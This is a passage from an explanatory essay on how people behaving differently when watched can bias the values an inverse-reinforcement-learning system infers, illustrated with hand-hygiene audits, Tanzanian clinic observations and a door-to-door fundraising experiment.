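# Whether being observed biases the human values that machines learn toward displayed norms

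## How a machine infers values from behavior, and how an audience enters the inference

A value learner is a computer system that infers what people want or value from records of what they do. Engineers build such systems because the goals they want a machine to pursue are hard to write down. Hardly anyone could write a formula for how much effort tidiness is worth, or how much risk a driver should take to save a minute. But people make these tradeoffs all day, and their choices leave records in purchase histories, video, and the logs of phones and work computers. A system that could infer the tradeoffs from these records would not need the formula.

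One trouble with this plan is that people act differently when they believe they are being watched or recorded, an effect called observer reactivity. In front of an audience, people tend to keep to a displayed norm, the standard of conduct they follow, or follow more closely, when others can see. They act on a private tradeoff, which is how they weigh benefits and drawbacks, when they believe nobody is looking. Much of the behavior a machine could learn from took place in front of other people or a camera, and a learner that overlooks this may mistake the norm for the tradeoff. Whether the norm is the better thing to learn, as some would say, is a separate question from whether a learner can tell the two apart.

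### From choices back to values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error which behavior earns the highest total. Chess suits this method because a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead receives a record of behavior and looks for the rewards that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and shows that economists had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice.

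Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists some everyday cases. A labor economist sees which job offers workers accept and wants to know what they value in a job. A health economist sees physicians' treatment decisions and wants the tradeoff between risk and benefit that lies behind them. In each case the log contains situations and choices, and never the reward itself. (Physicians, one may note, write their decisions into charts that colleagues and lawyers can read.)

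The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes chosen with the inferred preferences scored 16 to 24% better on the engineers' measure of route quality.

A simpler method, imitation learning, copies behavior without inferring its purpose. The system learns which acts tend to follow which situations and repeats them. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what people want, so that the system can work out what to do in situations missing from the record, but any error in the inferred values carries over to those situations too. If the people in the training data are on their best behavior, an imitator will reproduce that behavior in similar settings, while a value learner will apply a mistaken estimate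 of what they want in settings of every kind.

### The logistic choice rule and the audience term

To infer values from choices, the learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, and that the greater the advantage, the more often they do so. This allows for mistakes, whereas a single lapse would refute every hypothesis if the learner assumed that people always choose what is best for them. Choices would carry no information if it assumed that people choose at random.

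For a single act that a person may do or leave undone, the logistic choice rule makes this exact:

log-odds of the act = *b* − *c*

Here *b* is the benefit of the act to the person and *c* is its cost, both compared with not doing it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of doing the act to the probability of not doing it. They are zero when the person does it half the time, positive when more often, and negative when less often. Someone who does the act 80% of the time has log-odds of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a learner takes that number to be the act's net value to that person.

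With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to the exponential of its value. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) uses this rule and first divides each value by λ, which measures how noisy the choices are. As λ approaches zero, the person always takes the best option, and as λ grows, the options become equally likely. The two-option formula above sets λ to 1, so benefits and costs are measured in units of the person's noise.

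Economists and computer scientists justify the rule differently. Economists assume that a person always takes the best option, but that what is best depends partly on passing circumstances hidden from the observer, such as a mood or a sore back. If those influences have a certain bell-like distribution, the rule gives the exact probabilities of the person's choices. Computer scientists use the rule to describe someone who gains a little from varying their choices. Kang proves that both accounts imply the same probabilities, so observers cannot tell from behavior alone which is correct.

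In the economists' version, hidden influences such as mood are independent from one occasion to the next and favor no option on average, so their effects cancel out over enough records. An audience, however, pushes choices in the same direction whenever it is present, so more data will not remove its effect. A learner whose model has no separate term for the audience will count that effect as part of the act's value.

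The remedy, at least on paper, is to give it a place:

log-odds of the act = *b* − *c* + *A* × *w*

The number *w* is 1 when the person feels watched and 0 otherwise. *A* is the audience term, the part of the motive that comes from being seen to do the act. It may consist of immediate pleasure or embarrassment, or of expected consequences, such as a returned favor or a complaint to the manager. It is positive for acts that others approve of, negative for acts they disapprove of, and close to zero for acts that nobody judges. Few drivers care who sees them take the ring road, so the success of Google Maps is weak evidence about how well value learners would do with conduct that other people judge.

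The value of *w* depends on whether people believe they are being watched. A dummy camera that convinces people sets it to 1, and a working hidden camera leaves it at 0.

A naive learner fits the first formula to every record, as if no audience affected any of them, and an audience-aware learner fits the second.

### An act done 30% of the time alone and 60% when watched

Scrubbing out the office microwave after use takes effort, and others approve of it. Suppose a person does it 30% of the time when alone and 60% of the time when colleagues are in the room. The log-odds are log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, when alone and log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, when colleagues are present. The audience term is the difference, about 1.25.

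A naive learner that has seen only the watched occasions infers a net value of 0.41 and concludes that a clean microwave is worth the scrubbing to this person. In private, however, the benefit falls short of the cost by 0.85. The net value is positive on the watched occasions only because colleagues are present.

A record usually mixes watched and unwatched occasions, and the naive learner pools them. The overall rate is then 30% plus 0.3 times the percentage of occasions that were watched, and the inferred value changes as follows.

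| Share of records watched | Overall rate of the act | Net value a naive learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

Once more than two thirds of the records come from watched occasions, the sign flips. In general, if a person does the act at rate *p* when alone and *q* when watched, the flip comes at a watched share of (0.5 − *p*)/(*q* − *p*). For someone who did the act 45% of the time alone and 60% when watched, it would come at only a third. Someone who went from 10% alone to 40% when watched would never produce a flip, although the naive estimate would still be too high.

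The sign of the estimate matters because a machine that acts on inferred values takes whichever option scores higher, so a modest error that changes the sign completely reverses what the machine does. People who slightly favor an act do it slightly more than half the time, but there is no reason for the machine to reproduce that variation. With an estimate of −0.20 it never scrubs the microwave on the person's behalf, and with 0.28 it always does.

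More data can make the naive learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it starts with no preference between two hypotheses, a net value of 0.41 and one of −0.85. After ten watched occasions, six of them with scrubbing, the evidence favors the wrong value, 0.41, by about 7 to 1. After a hundred occasions in the same proportion, it favors that value by roughly 200 million to 1. The learner calculates the odds correctly but wrongly assumes that the presence of other people didn't affect the behavior.

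A change in noise alone cannot raise the rate at which the person scrubs the microwave from 30% to 60%. If being watched made the person pay closer attention, the rule would represent that as less noise. But halving the noise would double the log-odds, from −0.85 to −1.69, and lower the rate to 16%. More noise would move the rate toward 50% but never past it. Being watched must therefore have added something to the motive.

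The learner cannot determine the audience term from watched records alone. A net value of 0.41 with no audience term fits them perfectly, but so does a net value of −0.85 with an audience term of 1.25, or any other pair that adds up to about 0.41. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, which Rawat and Rust call the identification problem. To separate the net value from the audience term, the learner needs some variation in who is watching or outside knowledge about the audience's effect.

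Sometimes a learner can only partly correct for an audience, even if it knows how the audience distorts behavior. Suppose the audience term is 6, as it might be for an act whose omission would cause a scandal. When watched, the person with a private value of −0.85 then does the act 99.4% of the time, and one with a private value of 0.41 does it 99.8% of the time. A learner that knew the audience term exactly would still need about a thousand watched records to tell these two people apart, compared with a couple of dozen unwatched ones. Information loss is this fall in how much behavior reveals about private values, even to someone who knows how audiences distort it.

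### Good predictions from a wrong account

Engineers normally test a model by fitting it to some of the records and checking its predictions against the rest. The naive learner passes this test. It has learned from watched occasions that the person scrubs the microwave 60% of the time, and the rate is the same on the watched occasions held back for the test. An audience-aware learner that knew the true rates would also predict 60% for those occasions. The two learners disagree only about unwatched occasions, where the naive learner still predicts 60% but the true rate is 30%. The test doesn't reveal this error because it includes no unwatched occasions.

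Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress this distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel. A model can match the routes people take without recovering their preferences, and it may not predict what they would do after a toll or a road closure. Under their grading of evidence, success on trips held back from training supports only a claim about prediction, for the same population, the same network and the kinds of action in the data. Showing that a model has recovered what travelers value requires an actual intervention, or data for which the tester already knows the true values. Tran, Bui and Mai also warn that a flexible reward function can absorb things other than preferences, including observation errors and the selection of what gets observed.

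The framework separately models the environment, the person's goals, the randomness of their choices and the process of observation. Reactivity breaks this separation because observation changes what the person has reason to do.

An example from Rawat and Rust involves Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that economists could not tell directly from past sales what a lower tax would do. They instead estimated what Danes want from a car, with the tax as an explicit part of the price, and then computed how Danes would buy and trade cars at other rates. Removing an audience is like cutting the tax, except that the economists knew the tax and had it in their model, while the naive learner's model has no term for the audience that could be set to zero.

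### What people knew when current systems recorded them

How much of this matters in practice depends on the records engineers use. Three kinds in use in 2026 differ a good deal in what the people in them knew.

Robotics companies collect first-person video of people at work and at home because robots need examples of how hands handle objects. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) released 10,000 hours of such video in *RoboCap-10k*, recorded by employees in 11 countries who wore a 250-gram hat with six cameras during their paid shifts. The employees knew they were being recorded, since they signed consent forms and received money on top of their wages. Hughes and colleagues report that nobody uses the footage to evaluate individual workers. For *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), 12,227 paid contributors strapped phones to their heads and filmed themselves doing a named task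 in their own workplaces and homes. Most of the 10,124 hours show trades such as building work and garment making, but about a sixth come from households, where chores range from changing light bulbs to deep-cleaning kitchen appliances. These contributors had agreed that their recordings could be used to train AI and robotics systems.

Both teams describe the footage as unscripted, and *EgoLive* (2026), a similar collection of daily tasks, refers to "natural human behavioral priors". These descriptions fairly distinguish the footage from laboratory recordings, where someone hands the participant a cup and says when to lift it. They do not mean that people behaved as they would have without the camera. The camera presumably makes little difference to how someone grips a screwdriver. It could make more difference where people are tempted to cut corners, such as whether they put on goggles or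 wipe behind the oven. The footage cannot show how large the difference is, because it includes no record of what people did when they were not being filmed.

In April 2026 Meta began recording the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its employees in the United States, along with occasional screenshots, to train agents that operate computers. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* quotes an internal memo that told staff they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work". The employees therefore knew they were being recorded, but they had not volunteered, and at first they could not opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*. Jacobs reported in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that the tool also captured messages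 from colleagues abroad, whom Meta said it had notified.

Engagement logs, the records that online platforms keep of what users watch, like and share, are far larger than the other two kinds. The short-video platform in *UniFormer* (2026) has more than 400 million daily users and produces over 50 billion interaction logs a day. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, published a sample from the Chinese video company Kuaishou: 1.31 billion records of 50,000 users over 60 days in May and June 2026, or about 440 a day for each user. Each entry includes details such as the time, the video and its author, how long the user watched, and whether they liked or shared it, but not what the user believed about being logged. Most users probably know in a general way that the company keeps track, but that is very different from feeling watched while viewing a video, and the formula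 uses the feeling, not the general knowledge.

The same log can also contain acts with different audiences. Only the platform learns how long a user watched a video, whereas a share usually puts the video in front of someone else. Wang and colleagues trained separate parts of their recommender on watch time and on shares. On the live service, users shared the videos picked by the share-trained part about two and a half times as often as those picked by the part trained on watch time, but watched them for less than half as long. This shows that what a learner infers about people's preferences depends heavily on which of their acts it takes as evidence. It does not measure an audience term, since people share things for many reasons, and a short clip may be easier to pass on than a long one.

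### People present, later viewers and the learner itself

The formula has a single *w* for feeling watched, but three sorts of audience can lie behind it.

People who are present see the act as it happens. Hughes and colleagues mention, in explaining how they blur faces, that co-workers, customers and passersby regularly appear in the RoboCap footage. Most of them would have been there without the hat. A baker who works beside three colleagues every day is rarely alone at work, so much of what bakers do may almost never happen unwatched.

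Later viewers see only the record. For RoboCap they include annotators, who cut the recordings into episodes, and reviewers, who check every cut; elsewhere they might be managers, courts or the public. People's conduct depends on who they expect will see it, and those expectations can be wrong. Meta had said that its recordings were for training models. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that Meta paused the program in June 2026 because employee data had become visible across the company. Some staff had typed with only a machine in mind, so the possibility of colleagues seeing their keystrokes could not have affected what they typed then, though it might affect any later keystrokes.

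The remaining audience is the learner. Someone who knows that a system will adapt to their behavior can act in order to influence the system. *Showing versus Doing* calls its choice rule "doing" because the rule describes a person who is simply getting on with a task. A person who is showing the task to a learner also wants to make the right inference easy, and may exaggerate a movement or take a longer route because it is easier to read. Someone could also try to mislead the learner. TechRadar noted that Meta was preparing to lay off around 10% of its workforce as it began recording. An employee who expected the agent to take over their job would have had a motive to teach it badly, though this does not show that anyone did.

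Each of these audiences can have its own audience term, and the terms can differ in size and even in sign. If an experiment sends the colleagues out of the room but leaves the camera running, it estimates the effect of the colleagues but does not show what the person would do with the camera off.

### Reactivity and selection

A record can misrepresent private conduct even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose the person who scrubs the microwave 30% of the time does so regardless of colleagues or cameras. Over a hundred occasions, they scrub it 30 times and walk away 70 times. If they delete 50 of the recordings in which they walk away, 30 of the remaining 50 show scrubbing. The rate in the record is 60%, the same as before.

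Deleting recordings is a form of selection, because the conduct left in the record differs from the conduct removed. Reactivity changes the conduct itself. The two can look identical in the records, but they need different corrections. An audience term corrects for reactivity if the learner can estimate it. For the deleted recordings, that term would model an influence that didn't exist, since being watched never affected how the person acted. To correct for selection, the learner needs information about what is missing and why.

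Sometimes the people being recorded choose what to leave out. After more than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition, the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. More often, the makers of a dataset do the selecting. Hughes and colleagues cut idle time and walking between work points because a robot gains little from them. Treated as a fair sample of working life, their 10,000 hours would therefore suggest that workers almost never rest. Amirian and colleagues kept only the stretches in which the contributor's hands perform the named task, then balanced the hours across 56 types of task so that none would dominate. They note that the resulting mix does not reflect how often people do each task in the world. This matters little for teaching a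 robot how to clean an oven, but a value learner infers values from how often people choose an act over its alternatives, and in this dataset the company's requests and rebalancing largely determined how often each chore appears.

The two effects also interact, because people who can pause the recording have less need to behave well while it runs. They can pause it for the moments they would rather not show. If recorded behavior looked no better than usual after people got a pause button, they may have stopped minding the camera, or they may have learned when to pause it.

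## Hand washing and medical care with and without an observer

Researchers often call observer reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory that Western Electric ran at Hawthorne, near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1933, managers there closely supervised a selected group of workers as part of a research program, and the group's output rose. The usual explanation is that the workers produced more because they knew researchers were studying them. Researchers dispute whether the figures support this, because the managers changed other things at the same time. A 1981 reanalysis by Pitcher offered statistical evidence that output rose simply because the workers were learning.

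McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, excluded the factory data because of these other changes. They looked for studies designed to measure how being studied affects behavior and found 19, all but one from the health sciences. Twelve showed a statistically significant effect of some kind, five showed none, and two were probably too small to detect one.

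Some of the studies reported odds ratios, which here means the odds of an act among people who know they are being studied, divided by the odds among people who do not. A value learner could use these ratios directly, because the natural logarithm of an odds ratio is the audience term in the logistic formula. For the eight studies in which people were observed or knew they were being studied, the pooled odds ratio was 1.21, which gives an audience term of about 0.19.

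Few of the individual studies found an effect close to that average. Ten pediatricians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics cannot cure, in 17% of cases when researchers audiotaped their consultations and 46% when they did not. Obstetricians who knew that researchers were checking their estimates of babies' weights came within 10% of the true weight 68.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% in an earlier period. An obstetrician who is already trying cannot choose to be more accurate the way a pediatrician can choose to withhold a prescription. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that researchers should define the term whenever they use it.

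A larger body of research has tested whether people help, share or give more when others can see them. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 results from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.141, so visibility accounted for about 2% of the variation in behavior. The effect was stronger when a person was actually watching than when people only had the impression of being watched, and it was also stronger when their decisions had real consequences. Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020), in *Green when seen?*, tested people under both conditions. Observers watched them choose between finishing a laboratory session sooner and saving the electricity that a bank of lights was wasting. The study found no support for an effect of the observers.

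A learner therefore needs an estimate of how being observed affects the particular act in its records, with the particular audience present. Hand washing is useful to measure because sensors can count it when nobody else is in the room.

### Motion sensors in bars of soap

Ram, Luby and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Measures of Handwashing Behavior*, studied 100 households with small children in rural Bangladesh. They gave half the households bars of soap with a motion sensor inside. On the fourth or eighth full day after that, a fieldworker sat in the home for five hours and noted when people washed their hands. The sensors also recorded how often each household used the soap during the same five hours on earlier days, when no fieldworker was there.

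In the 21 households visited on the fourth day, average soap use in those hours rose from 3.4 to 4.8 times. In the 24 visited on the eighth day, it rose from 5.3 to 7.6. Ram, Halder and colleagues published the sensor results in a journal article, *Is structured observation a valid technique to measure handwashing behavior?* (2010), and reported a 35% rise in the median for all 45 households. Soap use at least doubled in 22% of households, but in 38% it rose by less than a fifth or not at all.

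Among the households visited on the fourth day, the six that reacted most had used about as much soap beforehand as the other 15. But the children's main caregivers in those six averaged 8.5 years of schooling, compared with 4.6 in the rest. Perhaps they had a clearer idea of what the visitor hoped to see.

Soap use in front of the fieldworker was also almost unrelated to soap use beforehand. Households in which someone used soap during the visit had previously averaged 1.52 uses per person per day, compared with 1.54 in households where nobody did. Five mothers washed their hands with soap before handing the interviewer a glass of water, and their households had previously used soap less often than the others, 1.0 times per person per day against 1.6. That last difference could easily be chance, since there were so few of these mothers and the study made so many comparisons.

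If the lack of a relationship is real, it is a bigger problem for a learner than the 35% rise. Subtracting a fixed audience term would correct the average, but it would not show which households wash their hands more when alone. However, the measurements may partly explain the lack of a relationship. The sensors registered an average of 6.3 soap uses during the five hours, while the fieldworkers saw only 1.8. The sensors could not tell hand washing from laundry or bathing, so the two counts might have matched poorly even if nobody had reacted to the visit.

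### Hospital dispensers with and without an auditor

In hospitals, the displayed norm is explicit. The World Health Organization lists five situations in which staff should clean their hands, such as before touching a patient, and auditors visit the wards to record how often staff do so. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) checked these audits against an electronic system in two units of a teaching hospital. For eight months, the system logged every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the auditors were.

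Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditor's sight at the same times. The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors came, so they had not simply arrived at busy times. Inside patient rooms, the rate did not change significantly.

Staff often know who the auditors are. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control specialist describes a nurse who, when the auditors walked in, got up and went to tell colleagues to wash their hands. Some hospitals tried using students as auditors, but staff soon recognized them too.

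Counts of dispenser use leave out the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands but didn't, so they can't be used directly in the logistic formula. A system in an intensive care unit in São Paulo detected those occasions too. According to *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, staff there cleaned their hands on 70.6% of the occasions when they should have while a human observer was present, and on 40.3% while none was. The audience term is 1.27, almost the same as for the office microwave. Some of the difference may have another cause, because the unobserved hours included nights.

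Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, avoided this problem by comparing the same rooms at the same time of day. A trained student openly observed staff in a German intensive care unit on ten mornings, while Wi-Fi-connected dispensers counted every use on those mornings and on others. Staff complied on 70% of the occasions the student saw. Rahe and colleagues reduced this figure by about a quarter to estimate an unwatched rate of 53%. But the dispenser counts were a third lower without the student (2.6 uses per patient per hour) than with the student (3.9), which would put the unwatched rate at about 47%. This small difference would lead a learner to conclude that staff slightly favor skipping hand cleaning in private, rather than slightly favor doing it.

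The size of the effect also depended on who was watching. When a well-known hygiene specialist observed the same unit in earlier years, compliance was between 80 and 85%. If the specialist and the student applied the same criteria, the specialist's audience term was nearly twice as large as the student's. By contrast, staff took almost the same amount of hand rub at each use whether or not the student was there. Rahe and colleagues note that taking the full amount adds at most a second.

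A more explicit norm may widen the gap between watched and unwatched conduct. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares studies in which observers watched staff both openly and secretly. Open observation raised compliance by 7 to 16 percentage points in studies from before the five occasions became the standard in 2009, and by 30 to 34 points in later studies. These ranges come from only a handful of studies, but the pattern makes sense because people who know exactly what an auditor is checking know what to display.

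### Tanzanian doctors and their visitors

Leonard and Masatu studied a more complicated behavior, how carefully doctors examine their patients. They worked in the Arusha region of Tanzania, where many of the people patients call "doctor" are clinical officers with two or three years of medical training. A doctor from the research team sat in on consultations with a checklist of the questions and examinations the national protocol requires.

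To learn what happened in consultations before an observer arrived, the researchers interviewed 320 patients at 11 facilities as they left (Leonard and Masatu, 2008, *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*). Of these patients, 211 had seen one of the 12 doctors whom the team observed, and the rest had seen other clinicians at the same facilities. Leonard and Masatu (2006) report in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* that the quality of care was steady before the team arrived and rose by 13 percentage points when it did. Quality then returned to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations, even though the observer was still in the room. Unobserved clinicians showed neither the rise nor the fall.

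The visitor gave the doctors no training or feedback, so the improvement must have come from greater effort. In a larger sample of 80 doctors and more than 1,100 consultations, the average doctor completed about half of the required steps, and about 10 percentage points more when the team first arrived.

Doctors in government facilities reacted most to being observed, and the others hardly reacted at all. Leonard and Masatu think that doctors outside the public sector were already working close to their best because their supervisors could act on what they found. Where supervisors lacked that power, inspection could be a formality. One doctor said that on a typical visit the supervisor sat in an air-conditioned car with the engine running and asked for the logbooks to sign.

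The displayed norm was less obvious for laboratory tests, because a doctor who orders few may be careless, while one who orders many may be trying to earn money from patients, who pay for them. Doctors in several organizations ordered more tests when the visitor first arrived, but in one organization they ordered fewer, and then more again as time passed. The head of one of that organization's facilities explained that it had asked for extra tests to catch hidden illnesses. Leonard and Masatu do not allege dishonesty, but they infer that the doctors were uncomfortable with the policy. In this case, the doctors' behavior under observation showed what they considered good practice, which their usual behavior hid.

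### What a learner would infer about hygiene and time

The table converts four of these results into audience terms.

| Act | Unwatched | Watched | Audience term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning hands when required, São Paulo | 40.3% | 70.6% | 1.27 | *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* |
| Cleaning hands when required, Germany | 47 to 53% | 70% | 0.7 to 1.0 | Rahe and colleagues |
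| Carrying out a required step in a consultation, Tanzania | about 50% | about 60% | 0.4 | Leonard and Masatu |
| Prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection | 46% | 17% | −1.4 | McCambridge and colleagues |

*The 5 moments for hand hygiene* cites a 2017 estimate by Stahmeyer and colleagues of the time hand hygiene takes in intensive care. They calculated that staff have 218 to 271 occasions a day to clean their hands for each patient. Full compliance would take 58 to 70 minutes per patient each day, or about 16 seconds per occasion.

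A naive learner would infer a net value of 0.88 from the watched occasions in São Paulo, meaning that staff consider clean hands worth more than 16 seconds of their time. It would infer −0.39 from the unwatched occasions, meaning the opposite. If it pooled the two, the inferred value would become positive once about a third of the records came from watched occasions. A machine planning nurses' rounds would allow time for hand cleaning at every step if it used the higher value, and none if it used the lower one.

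Most people would want the machine to use the higher value. A nurse who skips hand cleaning saves time, but the patient bears much of the infection risk and has no say in the decision. The tradeoff a nurse makes in private shows how one person weighs a few seconds of their own time against someone else's health, and the nurse might not defend it. Rahe and colleagues point out that the staff knew what to do, since they did it as soon as the student was watching.

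A machine that learned only from observed staff would still not learn how much time full compliance takes. In a unit with 16 patients, as in the German study, it would take 58 minutes per patient, or more than 15 hours of staff time a day. Seeing staff reach 70% compliance for two and a half hours does not show whether they could sustain it all day or which other tasks they put off. A machine that took the observed rate as normal might assign too few nurses and then blame missed hand hygiene on the nurses' character.

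Workload cannot fully explain poor care, although health workers often blame it. In focus groups cited in *Overworked*, Tanzanian health workers said that doctors rush when many patients are waiting, but Leonard and Masatu found poor care at a rural private facility that had almost no patients. To tell a lack of time from a lack of effort, a learner would need to know both how busy people were on each occasion and whether anyone was watching.

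The overall rates in these studies also don't show which occasions staff skip. Nurses who clean their hands half the time might choose at random, or they might clean them whenever the risk is high and skip the rest. In the second case, their behavior when unobserved reflects useful knowledge about risk that a uniform standard leaves out.

### When reactivity fades

If people get used to being watched, a long recording might solve much of the problem. Suppose the 13-point rise among the Tanzanian doctors shrinks steadily to zero over 15 consultations. It would then raise the average for those 15 by about 6.5 points, but the average for 150 consultations by less than one point. A learner could also use the decline to estimate the audience term, even without records of unwatched behavior, if it kept the records in order.

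A few other results also suggest that the effect of being watched fades. Ram and colleagues sent fieldworkers to nine of their households on three consecutive days, and average soap use during the visits went from 8.1 to 7.6 to 3.5, though nine households are too few to be conclusive. *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?* (Oda, 2019) discusses work suggesting that pictures of eyes, which some researchers have used to make people feel watched, work reliably only when people see them briefly.

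However, the decline may have other causes. A doctor who spends longer than usual on the first few patients will have a longer queue by the tenth, and may start to hurry whether or not being observed still affects how they work. Comparing observed doctors with unobserved clinicians does not rule this out, because the unobserved clinicians never slowed down.

The Tanzanian visitors were also unusually harmless, since they stayed in the room, said nothing about the doctors' work and had no power over them. Observers who come and go may have a fresh effect each time. The German hospital had audited hand hygiene for many years, and its staff still reacted to the student. In another Tanzanian study, *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016) compared the clinic records of 19,579 consultations on days with and without interviewers outside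 the building. The differences in malaria care were modest and not statistically significant. The effect on one measure, how often staff recorded a malaria test result, changed over the year but did not fade. The odds of recording a result were 20% higher on interview days in the first period, 24% lower in the second and 62% higher in the third.

The effect of being observed ends soon after the observer leaves. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found that an auditor raised dispenser use in the nearest room about 2.5-fold on two transplant wards, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. In the German unit, the effect ended as soon as the student left. This is discouraging for hospitals that hope to teach better habits through audits, but useful for a machine learning from hospital records, because records made soon after an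 audit can still show unwatched behavior.

A record of behavior that shows no decline over time is harder to interpret, because the person may not care about being watched or may always be watched. The Tanzanian doctors outside the public sector hardly changed when the visitor arrived, which Leonard and Masatu attribute to the constant scrutiny they were under. A learner that looked only for a decline would find little or none, and might wrongly take these doctors' careful work as the tradeoff they would make if no one were watching. The same could happen with the employees who wore RoboCap's camera hats. They may have forgotten the camera after a few weeks, but they were still working around co-workers and customers.

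## Giving to charity when a fundraiser is at the door

The hygiene studies could compare watched conduct with unwatched conduct, but a fundraiser is always present when someone donates at the front door. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, instead measured the effect of the fundraiser's presence by giving people a chance to avoid the fundraiser and counting how many took it.

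### Three kinds of visit

Between April and October 2008, fundraisers working for the study, most of them students, visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. They collected either for La Rabida Children's Hospital, a well-liked local institution, or for a hurricane research center in North Carolina that few residents had heard of.

The type of visit was assigned to streets at random. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour during which the fundraiser would come. A smaller group of 1,070 households got the flyer with a box to check if they did not want to be disturbed, and the fundraiser didn't knock if they checked it.

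People who like giving to the charity have a reason to be at home when they know a fundraiser is coming. People who don't want to give, but can say no without discomfort, have no reason to change their plans. Only people who expect the encounter to be unpleasant have a reason to stay away. They could keep their money by refusing at the door, so if they go to some trouble to avoid being asked, they must find refusing unpleasant.

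This separates donors who want to give from those who give because saying no feels worse than losing $5, though the two look identical on the doorstep. A warning makes willing donors more likely to open the door and reluctant ones less likely to. The check box makes avoidance almost effortless, so it should remove reluctant donors without affecting willing ones.

### Closed doors and missing small gifts

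About 41% of households opened the door to an unannounced fundraiser. The flyer lowered that share by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with the box lowered it by almost a quarter. About 12% of households checked the box when the visit was for the hospital, and 10% did when it was for the hurricane center.

The plain flyer hardly changed the share of households that gave. DellaVigna and colleagues think willing donors made sure to be home and reluctant ones made sure to be out, so the two effects canceled out. With the check box, the share that gave fell by 28% for the hospital, from about 7%, and by about 40% for the center, from about 5%.

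The decline was almost entirely in gifts of $10 or less, which fell by about half. The share of households giving more than $10 barely changed. Hardly anyone who missed the fundraiser made up for it by donating later. Only one of the 7,668 households gave $25 by mail or online, and no others gave that way.

The evidence that fewer people opened their doors is stronger than the evidence that fewer gave. Only about 55 households in the check-box group gave anything. In the raw figures, the share giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9%) than without any flyer (6.8%). The fall in giving appears once the analysis compares visits by the same fundraiser on the same day. This is the right comparison because the three kinds of visit did not all run throughout the study, and giving dropped as the financial crisis deepened that autumn. The fall is statistically significant for the two charities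 together, but not for the hospital alone.

### From closed doors to dollars

To put a price on refusing, DellaVigna and colleagues wrote down what a visit is worth to the household. In the version they estimated, a household that opens the door and gives *g* dollars gets

value = *a* × log(Γ + *g*) − *g* − *S* × (10 − *g*)

The altruism parameter *a* measures how much the household cares about giving to this charity, whether for the good the money does or for the pleasure of giving it. Γ controls how quickly the satisfaction levels off as the gift grows. The middle term is the money given. The last term is the social pressure, which is 10 × *S* for a household that refuses outright, shrinks with every dollar given, and disappears at $10, the median gift. This pressure is an audience term measured in dollars instead of log-odds, and a household can avoid it by not opening the door.

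Each unknown in the model needs some observed rate to pin it down.

| Unknown | What identifies it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the door without a warning | Doors opened on unannounced visits | 41% |
| Share of households that noticed and remembered the flyer | Boxes checked, and doors opened in the check-box group | 34% |
| How readily people change their plans | Doors opened for surveys that differed in pay and length | 4 percentage points per dollar at stake |
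| Altruism | Sizes of gifts, above all those over $10 | Zero for about 75% of households |
| Cost of refusing | Doors closed after a flyer, and the number of gifts of exactly $10 | $3.75 for the hospital, $1.44 for the center |

In a companion experiment, visitors asked 11,900 households in the same area to complete a 5- or 10-minute survey for nothing, $5 or $10. Because the payment was known, researchers could calculate how much more often people answered the door for each extra dollar offered. They could then use that rate to put a dollar value on not answering the door to a fundraiser.

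For the hospital, if refusing feels as bad as losing $3.75, people who have noticed the flyer and expect to refuse become roughly 15 points less likely to open the door (4 points per dollar × 3.75). Only 34% noticed it, so the average fall among all households that expect to refuse is about 5 points. Some of the other households give reluctantly and avoid the fundraiser less strongly, and a few willing donors make sure to be home. The net fall in the model is 3.8 points, compared with 4.0 in the data.

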